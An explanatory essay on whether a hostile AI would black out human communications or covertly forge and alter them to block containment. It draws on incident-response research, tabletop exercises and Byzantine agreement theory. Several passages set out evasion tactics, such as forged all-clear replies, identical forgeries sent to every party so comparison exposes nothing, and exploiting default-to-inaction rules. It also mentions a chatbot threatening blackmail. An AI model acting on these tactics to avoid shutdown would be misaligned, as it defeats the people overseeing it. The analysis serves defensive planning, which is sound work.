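# Covert corruption of communications versus overt blackout as an AI strategy

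## Why a human response to a hostile AI depends on communications

A misaligned AI is one that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend and would reject. If such a system began to act against people, no single person could stop it. An engineer who noticed the problem would have to tell a manager, the company would have to tell a government, and the government would have to reach the people who run data centres and networks. These messages would travel over channels such as phone networks, email systems, radio links and couriers. An AI that wanted to keep people from organising could cut those channels, or leave them running and falsify what they carry. It is unclear which attack it would choose, and this matters in practice because the two call for different defences.

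### Misalignment and loss of control

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review that grew out of the 2023 summit of governments at Bletchley Park, describes loss of control as one or more general-purpose AI systems operating outside anyone's control, when regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Misalignment alone does not meet this definition. For example, an early version of one leading chatbot told a user that it could blackmail and ruin them. Nobody had intended this, so the chatbot was misaligned, but its developer could still change it or switch it off.

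Misalignment can arise without anyone intending harm. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It had learned a goal that matched the intended one only during training.

Loss of control requires three conditions. The system must have sufficient capabilities, it must have a propensity to use them against human control, and people must deploy it where it has the access to do harm. Several of the capabilities the report lists directly involve communication, including persuasion and deception, which the report defines as behaviour that systematically produces false beliefs in others. Experts disagree widely about how likely any of this is. Some consider human extinction plausible, while others expect that AI will never have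 the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. The report judges that agents could not yet work alone for long enough, but it bases this largely on evidence from 2025. By its figures, the length of task that agents could handle had been doubling about every seven months.

Experts also disagree about what "loss of control" means. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a study from the research institute RAND, uses a looser definition, in which human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, compared many definitions and found that they differ even on whether control can be regained. They worry that this disagreement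 will lead people to raise false alarms over lesser events. Even if the communication line works, a laboratory could report a "loss of control" and the ministry could picture a different event.

### The messages that each step needs

Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, divides incident handling into detection, verification, response and recovery. Response has two parts: containment, which stops the incident by denying the AI the computers, networks and power it runs on, and threat neutralisation, which makes sure the AI does not return once those are restored. The framework covers only what follows detection and verification. Somani and colleagues examine the earlier stages, and find gaps in detection and escalation as well as containment. Combining the two accounts, and counting the decision to act as a separate step, gives five steps: detect, verify, escalate,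 decide and contain.

Detection starts with internal messages, from monitoring software to an engineer and from the engineer to someone with authority. Somani and colleagues point out that detection now relies on tests before release and on developers' own monitoring, with little validation by outsiders. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, call the result a detection asymmetry, in which developers see most hazards first but have the least institutional incentive to report them. The message also has to come early. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* treats loss of control as most likely to emerge gradually, and at level 5 of its warning scale corrective measures no longer work. An engineer who sees no warning in a log and takes no action is trusting a channel that the AI may be able to access.

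**Verifying** what has happened requires asking questions and getting answers, so messages must travel in both directions. A set of RAND exercises illustrates how much the response can depend on those answers. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes four runs of one scenario in which analysts and serving and former US officials played the president's senior security advisers. A cyberattack had struck vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, 26 people were dead in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible. If China had done it, the players saw an act of war and wanted to forestall further moves around Taiwan. If a rogue AI had done it, they wanted China's rapid help in locking down networks. They could hardly do both. To learn which it was, the government would have needed information from the companies that own or operate the affected networks.

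A two-hour exercise records what informed people say around a table, which may not be what a government would do. Still, the same dependence appeared in Europe. In *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026) put senior German, Dutch and French officials through an invented crisis in which criminals exploited a state-backed AI model. The scenario involved misuse rather than loss of control, but the officials had no trustworthy way to assess the model themselves and had to rely on whatever its developer chose to share.

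To escalate a warning, the company has to get it to a public authority that will take it seriously. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2025) compares some of the legal deadlines for reporting. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives developers two days to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. California's SB 53 allows 24 hours when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and New York's RAISE Act allows 72 hours for safety incidents.

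Most of the triggers, though, apply only after harm has occurred. Gomez and colleagues note that under SB 53, the escape or theft of a model's weights (the files that make up the trained system) counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death, injury or property damage. The one trigger they found that does not require confirmed harm covers a model that deceives its own developer to subvert controls. They would add more like it, modeled on the World Health Organization's rule that a country must report any case of smallpox at once.

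One of the ten incidents they studied shows how a warning can fail even when no attacker interferes with communications. OpenAI's internal systems had flagged violent conversations with a user who later carried out a school shooting, and the company allegedly did not alert the authorities. Gomez and colleagues' proposed framework would also have discarded the case, because the AI did not cause the shooting. Somani and colleagues add that there is no clear threshold for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response. A government therefore has little reason to expect a call from a laboratory at any given moment, and would not find it unusual to hear nothing.

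**Decide.** The warning then has to convince someone with the authority to act on it, and it may be unclear who that is. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, treats clearly defined authority to take disruptive action as a condition of effective response. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) finds that the US government's AI Action Plan leaves questions of authority open. In the European exercises, officials without agreed triggers spent their time debating what they were facing.

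The more harm a response would cause, the more confident the decision-maker must be that the warning is true. Gruetzemacher sorts containment into three classes. Class 0 disrupts at most a single data centre. Class 1 restricts critical infrastructure, such as by shutting down whole cloud regions or cutting networks. Class 2 shuts down infrastructure widely, including electrical power, and would probably harm billions of people through the loss of medical, food and water supplies. Gruetzemacher requires "extremely high-confidence verification" and the highest political authorisation for Class 2.

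Gruetzemacher argues that the response should work even where detection and verification work badly, yet its most drastic measure requires a kind of verification that the framework does not describe. In a footnote, Gruetzemacher concedes that this verification may not come quickly and suggests standing protocols that would take effect by default if nobody could reach the people who control the infrastructure.

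Containing a hostile AI requires sending orders to data-centre operators, network companies and perhaps power companies, and every recipient must believe that the order is genuine and applies to them. The players in all four American exercises wanted to shut down vulnerable machinery, but doubted that the government could do it without the companies that build and run it, some of which are abroad. They also wanted a back channel to China. In one exercise, participants said that a rogue AI like the one in the scenario would probably have already compromised much of the world's telecommunications, making ordinary channels unreliable. They did not say whether those channels would be down or carrying false messages.

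Some containment needs no messages between people. Stock exchanges halt trading automatically when prices fall too fast, and Gruetzemacher proposes similar circuit-breakers for AI, with disconnection as the default if the breaker itself fails. But these are mainly for accidents, in which the trouble stops once the systems are disconnected from each other. Against an AI that adapts and resists, the framework prescribes deliberate steps, with higher authorisation for each harsher one, and keeps every step in force until verification confirms that the threat has gone. A response to a hostile AI therefore depends most on people believing each other's messages, even after the shutdown, since a false all-clear could undo the whole response. Defenders who cut networks may also cut the lines they need for the next order.

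### Availability and integrity

Security engineers distinguish between a message that does not get through and a message that is not what it claims to be. NIST's *information security*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency that takes its wording from federal law, defines availability as "ensuring timely and reliable access to and use of information". Integrity means guarding against improper modification or destruction. It includes authenticity, so a message that names the wrong sender fails the test even if every word arrives as written. (A third property, confidentiality, concerns who may read a message. An AI that merely listened would learn its opponents' plans, but their messages would still arrive intact.)

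A blackout is an attack on availability that users can see. Covert corruption leaves channels apparently working while the attacker forges, alters, delays or withholds messages. Forging and altering break integrity. Delaying and withholding are failures of availability by NIST's wording, even when nobody notices, because access is no longer timely or reliable. The distinction between the two strategies therefore closely, but not exactly, matches the one between availability and integrity. A dead phone and a secretly withheld email both keep a message from arriving, but people can tell that the phone is dead. Computer science has a formal theory of channels that drop, delay, alter or forge messages, which also treats these faults separately.

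### One warning, two attacks

Suppose a laboratory discovers at two in the morning that one of its models has been copying itself to outside servers. The duty officer needs to tell the government's emergency desk to have the model shut down immediately at three named data centres.

In the first version, the AI has cut the line. The officer picks up the phone, hears nothing, tries a mobile and then email, and finally sends a colleague by car with a written note. The officer knows immediately that the warning has not arrived. The emergency desk was not expecting a call, so its staff will learn of the outage only when they try to use the line or someone reports it. Hours may pass, which could be enough time for the model to spread much further, but neither side holds a false belief about what the other has said.

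In the second version, the line works. A false message reaches the desk on time, from the right sender and in the usual format, saying that a model showed a fault during testing, that engineers have isolated it, and that the government need do nothing. The desk files the report. The laboratory receives an equally false reply confirming that the three data centres are shutting down. With that confirmation on the screen, the officer has no reason to send anyone out in a car. Both sides think the matter is in hand until someone compares the two texts or notices that the data centres are still running.

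The second attack is much harder for the AI. It has to intercept the warning, recognise it, rewrite it quickly and imitate both parties well enough to convince people who may know each other. If it makes a mistake, the laboratory and the government learn that something is tampering with their messages, which is strong evidence for the warning. Cutting the line requires none of this skill, but it leaves the officer free to look for another way to communicate.

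### Why the answer decides where the money should go

An AI able to do either would have to weigh these drawbacks, and a defender with a limited budget has to guess which it would choose. The defender can prepare for a blackout with spare lines, radios, backup power, couriers and standing instructions for people who receive no orders. The defences against covert corruption are authentication, which shows who sent a message and that nobody changed it on the way; two-person rules, which require two authorised people to approve an action; and out-of-band verification, which means confirming a message through a separate channel.

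Purchases that protect against a blackout overlap only partly with those that protect against covert corruption. A second phone line helps a great deal when the first is dead, but very little when the AI controls both. A digital signature doesn't help if the message never arrives. Strict authentication could even do harm in a blackout, if it led a data-centre operator to turn away a colleague carrying a written note.

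Companies also have a stronger commercial incentive to prevent outages than to prevent tampering. Banerjee and Aarne (2026) argue in *AI Integrity* that markets already look after the availability of AI systems, because every outage costs the provider revenue and customers, while integrity gets too little attention. They are writing about tampering with AI models, not messages, but phone companies have much the same incentives, since customers complain about a dead line within minutes but cannot complain about an altered message they believe is real. Commercial pressure therefore already pays for part of the defence if a misaligned AI would choose a blackout, but much less of the defence will exist without deliberate funding if it would choose corruption. Designers of the new channels that Somani and colleagues recommend, such as mandatory incident reporting and protected routes for employees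 who want to raise an alarm, will also have to decide whether to spend first on making them hard to cut or hard to fake.

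## Dropping, delaying, altering and forging messages

An attacker who controls part of a channel can do only a few things to a message. *Unanimity in an Unknown and Unreliable Environment* (Dolev, 1981), a study of how computers in a network can agree when some of them misbehave, lists four. A faulty relay can alter a message, block it, send it to the wrong place, or send conflicting versions to different recipients. To the intended recipient, a misdirected message looks the same as a dropped one. The attacker's other options are to delay, replay or forge messages. In the table, a signature means a mark that only the sender can produce and anyone can check.

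| Interference | What the attacker does | What the receiver can notice | What changes if senders sign |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drop | Stops a genuine message for good | Silence, if the receiver expected a message | Nothing |
| Delay | Holds a genuine message and releases it later | Lateness, if the receiver knows when it should have come | Nothing, unless the signed text includes the time |
| Replay | Sends an old genuine message again | Stale or repeated content | The signature still passes; a signed date or serial number exposes the copy |
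| Alter | Changes the content on the way | Garbled or implausible content | The signature no longer matches |
| Forge | Invents a message in someone else's name | An odd request or style | The message has no valid signature |
| Tell different people different things | Sends each recipient a different version | Nothing, until the recipients compare | Two contradictory signed versions prove that the signer lied |

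To notice that a message is missing, a receiver needs a deadline for its arrival. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) shows how to set one using the longest time μ that a message can take to produce and deliver, and the largest difference τ between the sender's and receiver's clocks. If the sender should start a message at time T, and nothing has come by T + μ + τ on the receiver's clock, something is wrong. Suppose a laboratory reports to the government's emergency desk every day at noon, each report takes at most ten minutes to produce and deliver, and the clocks agree to within a minute. The desk's deadline is then 12:11. If the laboratory calls only when there is trouble, the desk has no deadline, and an attacker can drop the call without the desk noticing.

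Lamport and colleagues suggest having every participant send either the message or a note that there will be none. An attacker who wants to hide a dropped warning must then forge the note, which is more work. If messages have a deadline, a long delay has the same effect as a drop, because the receiver ignores whatever arrives late. A delay that ends before the deadline gives the receiver no sign of tampering, and the harm it does depends on how fast events are moving.

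Replay can also discredit an honest sender. *Byzantine Agreement with Authentication* (Gong, Lincoln and Rushby, 1995) describes how a faulty computer could save a signed message from one round of agreement and insert it into a later one. The honest sender then appears to have signed two contradictory values, and everyone else concludes that it is lying. Senders can prevent this by signing something fresh along with the text, such as the time, a serial number, or a random number that the receiver has just supplied.

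Gong and colleagues also sort faults by who can see them. A manifest fault, such as a missing or badly formatted message, is visible to every working receiver. A symmetric fault gives every receiver the same wrong value, and an arbitrary fault can give one receiver a good value and another a bad one. A blackout is a manifest fault, while covert corruption can be symmetric or arbitrary. Symmetric corruption has an advantage for the attacker, because if an AI sends the same forged all-clear to the ministry and to the data centres, they won't find a discrepancy by comparing messages.

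### Two generals and a messenger

Even an attacker who can only drop messages limits what two people can agree on. The standard illustration is the Two Generals problem, which *Common knowledge revisited* traces to the computer scientist Jim Gray in 1978. Two generals are camped on hills on either side of an enemy. They win if they attack together, but the enemy will destroy either army if it attacks alone. They can communicate only by messenger, whom the enemy may catch.

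General A sends General B a message to attack at dawn. If it arrives, B knows the plan, but A does not know that B knows, so A does not dare attack. If B sends back a confirmation and it arrives, A knows that B knows, but B cannot tell whether it arrived and has to worry that A is still hesitating. A could confirm the confirmation, but would then have the same worry about B. *Knowledge and common knowledge in a distributed environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) states that each delivered message adds at most one level of knowledge. A guaranteed joint attack needs all the levels at once, a condition called common knowledge.

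No cleverer exchange would help. Suppose that some finite exchange were enough. The general who sends the last message cannot tell whether it arrives, and so will attack either way. The generals must attack together, so the other general must also attack either way. The last message therefore makes no difference and can be dropped. Repeating the argument removes every message, until the generals are attacking without having agreed on anything. Halpern and Moses proved that any procedure that rules out a lone attack also guarantees that neither general ever attacks. *A computer scientist looks at game theory* points out that this holds even when every messenger happens to get through, because the possibility of loss is enough to prevent an attack.

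How much this matters for containing an AI depends on whether acting alone is worse than not acting. For a simple warning it isn't, because the laboratory wants the emergency desk to act, and the desk can do so without being sure that the laboratory knows. Shutting down only one of three data centres is also usually better than shutting down none. The problem is serious when partial action does harm. For example, three operators may need to disconnect in the same minute, because a model that detects one site going offline could copy itself out of the others. Similarly, two rival governments may each be willing to switch off their own systems only if the other does.

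Engineers normally deal with the problem by accepting a small risk. If each messenger gets through nine times in ten, and the losses are independent, sending three leaves a one-in-a-thousand chance that none arrives. This calculation is unreliable against a hostile AI, because an attacker who caught one messenger on purpose can probably catch all three. Even for ordinary failures, the probability of loss is often quite difficult to characterise, according to *A computer scientist looks at game theory*.

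A better, though partial, solution is for people to agree on a plan in advance, in the same room. Halpern and Moses showed that nothing can become common knowledge over an unreliable channel unless it would also be common knowledge with no communication at all, and a plan agreed this way meets that condition. This supports Gruetzemacher's standing protocols, which take effect by default. They do not guarantee simultaneous action, though. If the trigger is a missing daily message, an attacker can let the message through to one site and block it at another, and only the second site will act.

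*What Distributed Computing Got Wrong* (2026) rejects the problem itself, arguing that the impossibility follows from treating each message as a separate one-way act. If communication consisted of two-sided transactions that either complete for both parties or leave both unchanged, a completed transaction would itself be common knowledge and the chain of confirmations would never start. This conclusion follows from the assumption, which two people shaking hands across a table come close to satisfying. The argument is much less convincing for a long-distance line that an enemy controls, because any such transaction has to travel as signals, and the enemy can cut the line after one side has received the last signal it needs but before the other has.

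### Three generals, one of them a traitor

Lamport and colleagues moved the enemy inside the army. (Lamport later admitted to having stolen the generals from the older puzzle, in the belief that a problem gets more attention if it comes with a story. In the first version they were Albanian.) A commander sends an order, "attack" or "retreat", to a number of lieutenants, who can then talk among themselves. Any of them, including the commander, may be a traitor. A solution must meet two conditions:

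- All loyal lieutenants obey the same order.
- If the commander is loyal, every loyal lieutenant obeys the order the commander sent.

The version with unsigned, or "oral", messages generously assumes that messages between loyal generals arrive intact, that the receiver knows who sent each one, and that everyone can detect a missing message. Only the traitors lie, but they can lie about anything, including what another general told them.

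With three generals, one traitor is enough to defeat every procedure. Suppose the commander is loyal and orders both lieutenants to attack, but Lieutenant B is a traitor and tells Lieutenant A that the commander said "retreat". A now has conflicting messages. Because the commander is loyal, a correct procedure must make A attack.

Now suppose the commander is the traitor and orders A to attack and B to retreat. B is loyal and truthfully tells A that the commander said "retreat". A has heard the same messages as before, so A cannot tell whether the commander or B is the traitor. Any procedure that made A attack when B was lying must also make A attack now.

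B hears "retreat" from the commander and a report of "attack" from A, and by the same reasoning must obey the commander and retreat. One loyal lieutenant attacks while the other retreats, so the traitor has split the army. Lamport and colleagues warn readers to be very suspicious of informal arguments like this one, because equally plausible ones have "proved" false results. This result is correct, however, and they cite a rigorous proof.

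The same thing could happen to a ministry that receives a shutdown request from a laboratory while a data-centre operator reports that the laboratory told the operator to carry on. The laboratory or the operator may be compromised, or both may be honest and a line may have been corrupted. For unsigned messages, Lamport and colleagues treat a failed line as if one of the parties at its ends had failed.

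To withstand *m* traitors with unsigned messages, a group needs at least 3*m* + 1 generals, so that more than two-thirds are loyal. If 3*m* generals could cope with *m* traitors, then three generals could each play the parts of *m* of them, run the same procedure, and cope with one traitor, which is impossible. Getting the loyal lieutenants to attack within ten minutes of one another is just as hard as getting them to agree exactly.

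With four generals and one traitor, a simple procedure works. The commander sends the order to three lieutenants, each lieutenant tells the other two which order it received, and each follows the majority of its three values. If one lieutenant lies, each loyal lieutenant still has two true values and one false one. If the commander sends three different orders, the lieutenants all apply the same rule to the same three values, so they reach the same decision. This takes nine messages. Handling two traitors requires seven generals and, if the procedure is followed literally, 156 messages.

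**If orders are signed, three generals can cope with one traitor.** A lieutenant cannot misreport what the commander said, because the report has to carry the commander's signature. If B is the traitor, B cannot forge a signed order to retreat, so A holds only the order to attack. If the commander is the traitor and signs both orders, the lieutenants show them to each other. Both then hold the same conflicting orders, know that the commander is a traitor, and apply a rule fixed beforehand, such as retreating when orders conflict. Lamport and colleagues extend this to any number of traitors by having each lieutenant countersign every new order and pass it on. With two traitors, the group needs at least four members for agreement to mean anything, because there must be two loyal members to agree.

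The guarantee against "any number of traitors" holds only under certain conditions. Decentralized Thoughts (2019), a blog on distributed computing, describes the version Dolev and Strong proved in 1983, which withstands any number of traitors short of the whole group and takes one more round of messages than there are traitors. Everyone must work in step, with deadlines, and know everyone else's keys in advance. Loyal members must also be able to reach one another. If the commander is a traitor, the procedure guarantees only that loyal members agree. For example, if the fixed rule is to retreat when orders conflict, a traitorous commander can cause a unanimous retreat by signing two conflicting orders. The same tactic would be enough for an AI that wants to stay switched on if the fixed rule is to do nothing.

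### Counting separate paths

Messages between a laboratory and an emergency desk usually pass through exchanges, routers and mail servers, some of which an AI might control. The natural defence is to send the same message by several separate paths, meaning paths that share no intermediary. If the sender and receiver are both uncompromised and the attacker controls at most *t* intermediaries, it can interfere with at most *t* of these paths.

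If the attacker can only silence intermediaries, *t* + 1 paths are enough. With *t* = 2, the laboratory needs three, so that if the attacker silences two, the third still delivers the message. The desk can believe that single copy because the attacker cannot alter messages.

If the intermediaries can lie, the laboratory needs 2*t* + 1 paths, where *t* is the number of paths the attacker controls. Here *t* is two, so it needs five. Dolev's rule is to accept a value once *t* + 1 copies carry it. If three copies read "shut down" and two read "all clear", the desk can accept "shut down", because the attacker controls only two paths and could not have forged all three copies. With four paths, the desk might see a tie. Three paths are enough when the two intermediaries can only stay silent, but if they lie, the desk would see "all clear" twice and "shut down" once, giving the attacker's message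 a majority.

Franklin and Wright (2000) give both counts in *Secure Communication in Minimal Connectivity Models*. They credit the one for liars to *Perfectly Secure Message Transmission* by Dolev, Dwork, Waarts and Yung (1993), who also kept the message secret from the intermediaries. The same doubling appears when a whole network has to agree. In *Connectivity requirements for Byzantine Agreement under restricted types of failures*, Hadzilacos found that with *t* faulty members, the number of separate paths must exceed *t* if those members only omit messages, and 2*t* if they may do anything. The limit on the number of traitors still applies, so withstanding two liars without signatures takes seven members and five separate paths between any two of them.

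Franklin and Wright also showed that accepting a small chance of error does not reduce the number of paths needed on ordinary lines. It does reduce the number on channels where a relay cannot send different messages to its two neighbours, such as radio, where both receive the same signal. On those channels, *t* + 1 paths are enough to make the chance of error arbitrarily small.

With signed messages, *t* + 1 paths are enough on any kind of line. Lamport and colleagues proved that signatures work as long as the loyal members remain connected to one another, and three separate paths guarantee one clean connection when the attacker controls two intermediaries. If the desk receives one copy with a valid signature and two without, it discards the two and is in the same position as if they had never arrived.

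The defender therefore needs one more path for each additional intermediary that might go silent, and two more for each that might lie. Signatures reduce the two to one, because altering or forging a message then achieves no more than dropping it. The attacker can still drop or delay messages, replay undated ones, and do whatever a stolen key allows.

This saving depends on the signatures remaining secure. If they were broken, a defender who had cut five paths to three would again be outvoted two to one. Gong and colleagues stress that broken authentication is more serious than the faults the system is built to tolerate, because it removes an assumption on which the whole proof rests. They recommend adding signatures to procedures that already work without them, so that a broken signature scheme removes only the extra protection. For a government's most important lines, keeping the two extra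 paths seems worthwhile.

Separate paths are harder to get than the arithmetic implies. Desmedt (2019), in *Private and Reliable Communication with Untrusted Components*, explains that a sender cannot safely use one path and switch to another only when no acknowledgement comes back, because the attacker can forge the acknowledgement. Desmedt also argues for counting platforms as well as machines. A weakness in one router is easy to exploit in every other router running the same software, so five paths through one manufacturer's equipment may amount to a single path for an AI that has found the flaw.

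Today's internet makes the job harder still. When Desmedt and two colleagues tried to build a system that guaranteed separate paths for messages, they found that modern routers drop packets that specify their own route, and that companies keep the layout of their networks private. A later attempt sent messages through competing email providers, on the assumption that Google and Microsoft would not conspire. For countries where the government controls both the network and the post, Desmedt suggests using pigeons. In a 2009 test in South Africa, a pigeon carried a four-gigabyte memory card.

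### How institutions differ from generals

All these results assume a known upper limit on the number of traitors, and nobody has a good way to set one for a misaligned AI. Dolev explains why the limit is necessary. If one member's message differs from what everyone else reports, that member may be faulty, but the two of you may also be the only reliable members left. Only a limit on the number of traitors rules this out. An official who doubts every screen in the building is in much the same position, and cannot find out which screens are right by checking more of them.

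The models also treat traitors and loyal participants as fixed, separate groups. In MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes on the problem, a faulty process can send any message but cannot affect another process's state or outgoing messages. People are different because others can persuade them. An engineer who believes a forged log will pass on its contents in good faith, under a genuine signature, to colleagues who have good reason to trust it. In the model's terms, a loyal general has started to behave like a traitor without changing sides, so the number of traitors can grow during the exchange.

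The parties can also agree on something false. Lamport and colleagues point out that a faulty sensor may supply a meaningless value, and that their procedures only ensure that everyone uses the same value. If the AI falsifies the monitoring data before anyone reads it, a ministry, a laboratory and three data centres could follow a perfect procedure and still agree that nothing is wrong. Lamport and colleagues propose redundant sensors as a remedy, such as several radars in a missile defence system. The equivalent for a data centre might be a power meter that the AI cannot reach.

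Institutions also rarely decide by majority. A minister's order counts for more than contrary reports from three clerks, and a data-centre operator who has heard from the one person with authority to order a shutdown is unlikely to poll six colleagues first. This lets a hierarchy act quickly, but an attacker who can imitate one senior person may not need to corrupt a third of the participants. Offices also don't work in synchronised rounds, and many have no rule for what to do when an expected message doesn't arrive.

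People are better placed than the generals in other ways. The proofs concern the worst case, in which the traitor knows the whole procedure and never makes a mistake, and each message contains only a value, so the recipient has nothing else to judge. A real shutdown order comes with reasons and details, from someone the recipient may have known for years, and the recipient can ask a question the attacker did not prepare for. The theorem rules out only a procedure that always works, and three people with one liar among them will sometimes catch the liar.

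## Whether a blackout works as an alarm

A blackout works as an alarm only if people notice the cut, conclude that someone has attacked them, and respond effectively. A common argument against an AI using a blackout, that sudden silence would expose it and unite people against it, assumes all three. People who lose their own connection notice, but few conclude that they are under attack, and an attack is in fact rarely the cause. How well they respond depends mostly on what they prepared beforehand and on what the attacker does during the blackout.

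### Who notices

People in a blackout notice it when they try to use their phones, but people outside, who may have to send help, often depend on instruments that can mislead. Iran's government cut the country off from the internet from 8 to 25 January 2026, during mass protests, and again from 1 March to 26 May, during a war with Israel and the United States. *A Multi-Perspective Study of the Internet Shutdown in Iran* (Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka, 2026) compares several ways of observing this from abroad. Automated scans found about 935,000 Iranian machines before the January cut and about 2% of that number at the lowest point. But the routing tables, in which networks announce the addresses they can reach, barely changed. Iranian networks kept announcing more than 80% of the country's address blocks, which is normal for Iran, while the national gateway discarded the traffic. Anyone watching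 only the routing tables would have thought the country was online.

After each restoration, the scans counted too many machines instead of too few, eventually reaching about 3.3 million, 3.6 times the original number. Most of these machines did not exist. Equipment at the gateway was generating replies for addresses across the country, including some that cannot belong to any machine. An AI that controlled a gateway could do this deliberately during a blackout, so that the network would appear to be working in a quick check from outside.

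Instruments that measure actual traffic did much better. *Iran's January 2026 Internet Shutdown* (Aceto, Persico and Pescapè, 2026) reports that traffic fell to almost nothing in a little over two hours, and that several monitoring groups observed the drop. It also describes ten days of smaller cuts beforehand, some affecting only single exchanges or phone masts. Phones showed a connection but apps would not load, and the cuts might have been too small to show up in national figures. In June 2025 the government had reduced international traffic by about 90% while leaving the routes in place, which Aceto and colleagues call a "stealth blackout".

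An AI that wanted to isolate one laboratory could cut off communications to that building alone, rather than to a whole country. Only the people inside would be certain to notice. Staff at the government's emergency desk would notice only if they were expecting a message at a set time.

### From an outage to an attack

Someone who notices an outage still has to guess its cause. Suppose a region has ten outages a year from ordinary faults and a 1% chance each year of a hostile one. Over 100 years, it would have about 1,000 ordinary outages and one hostile one, so the chance that any particular outage is hostile is about 0.1%. If the yearly chance of an attack were 10%, this would rise to only about 1%.

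Suppose that a hostile attack happens once a century and always makes phones, internet and radio fail at the same moment, and that ordinary causes do this once in 1,000 years. In 1,000 years there would be ten hostile failures and one ordinary one, so the chance that such a failure is an attack is 10 in 11, or about 91%.

| What people observe | Ordinary cases in 1,000 years | Hostile cases in 1,000 years | Chance that it is hostile |
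| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One regional outage | 10,000 | 10 | 0.1% |
| Phones, internet and radio fail together | 1 | 10 | 91% |
| The same, if ordinary causes do it once in 20 years | 50 | 10 | 17% |

These numbers are invented, and the result depends heavily on how often ordinary causes disable everything at once. Phone masts, internet exchanges and radio transmitters often share power supplies and cables, so one storm or grid failure can disable all of them. If that happens once in 20 years, the chance that a total blackout is an attack drops to 17%. It would drop further if the AI could wait for a storm or if it cut off its targets one at a time.

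"Hostile" also covers foreign states and criminals. If an AI were behind one hostile attack in ten, the chance that an AI had caused the loss of all three channels would be only about 9%. That is plenty of reason to investigate, but it is far below the confidence Gruetzemacher would require before anyone shut down the power grid.

The public had some practice at this kind of guessing during a run of outages in November 2026. The Associated Press story *Tech outages are piling up. Could AI make them the new normal?* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) describes them, and a later version, KSL's *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, gives the dates. Microsoft's email and workplace tools failed around the world on 11 November. On 13 November a fault in the Federal Aviation Administration's network stopped departures across the United States for more than four hours, the longest such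 stop in 25 years. JPMorgan Chase had payment delays on 16 November. On 17 November Apple and the Marriott hotel chain had outages, and the National Security Agency lost an internal network used for classified messages.

Conspiracy theories spread on social media, and Microsoft said that AI agents had not caused its outage. The government and the companies found no evidence of a cyberattack or of any link between the failures. They gave mundane explanations, including a defect in an earlier network fix, a software bug and a faulty internal update.

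TechRadar's *Yes, it's been the worst week of major outages for 13 years* (2026) reports an analysis by the researcher Rohit Krishnan, who found that the sequence was probably the worst since August 2013. If ordinary causes produce a week this bad about once in 13 years, and a hostile campaign has a 1% chance of happening each year and would always look like this, then the chance of an attack was about one in nine before those explanations came in. This is a crude estimate from a single event, but it is more than a hundred times the figure for one regional outage. A chance that high would have justified many phone calls, and the calls would have gone through because no region lost phones, internet and radio together.

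AI did contribute indirectly to the outages. AI tools had found serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use, and organisations were hurrying to patch them. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, blamed this patching for the National Security Agency's outage. If such patching makes ordinary outages more common, each outage becomes weaker evidence of an attack. With twenty ordinary outages a year instead of ten, the 0.1% in the table would halve.

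Experts can guess wrong too. When the web security firm Cloudflare failed in November 2025, its chief executive, Matthew Prince, suspected an attack, according to The Week's *Blackouts*. The cause was a file that had unexpectedly doubled in size. The failure also took down Downdetector, which people use to check whether other sites are down. A real intrusion can also happen without a blackout. In the same month as the 2026 outages, someone broke into an unclassified CIA system, and the Associated Press learned of it from an anonymous source.

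### An obvious attack by an unknown attacker

People can know that an attack has happened without knowing how to respond. In RAND's four Robot Insurgency exercises, held in 2025, the attack was obvious but the players did not know who was responsible, and they could not both confront China and work with it against a rogue AI. Smith and colleagues report that terrorists were a third possibility, which would have called for a broad coalition, preferably including China.

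Players in all four exercises also worried that more attacks might follow, and this uncertainty pushed them towards more aggressive and disruptive measures. A blackout would probably make this worse, because reports from the affected places would stop. A government that wrongly blamed another country might spend the first days of an AI's escape preparing for war with that country, which would help the AI.

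The players did find some steps that made sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, and isolating data centres that might be compromised. Isolating data centres could seriously hurt a rogue AI, even if the officials who ordered it suspected Chinese hackers. So a blackout could still trigger a useful response even if nobody identifies the attacker, as long as the response covers the right machines and the order can reach them.

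The exercises do not show how long it would take to identify AI as the attacker, because the organisers told the players. One week passed in the scenario between the two halves, and the players then learned that AI agents were responsible. Each exercise had between 11 and 14 players, and one had no current or former senior principals. The exercises also offer little support for the idea that an obvious attack unites the public. When players in two of them discussed what to ask of civilians, some wanted people to destroy dangerous machines themselves, while others feared that civilians would wreck equipment needed for the recovery.

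### When governments cut people off

Governments have cut off their own citizens' communications often enough for researchers to study how people respond. Egypt is the best-known case in which a shutdown seems to have backfired. In the early hours of 28 January 2011, after three days of protest, Hosni Mubarak's government shut down the internet and mobile phone networks. Hassanpour (2017), in *Decentralization of Revolutionary Unrest*, follows events minute by minute on 25 January, before the shutdown, and contrasts them with the 28th. On the 28th, protests that had stayed around Tahrir Square broke out all over Cairo. By six in the evening they had overwhelmed the police, and the government called in the army. Slee (2011), discussing an earlier paper by Hassanpour, says that one gathering became eight.

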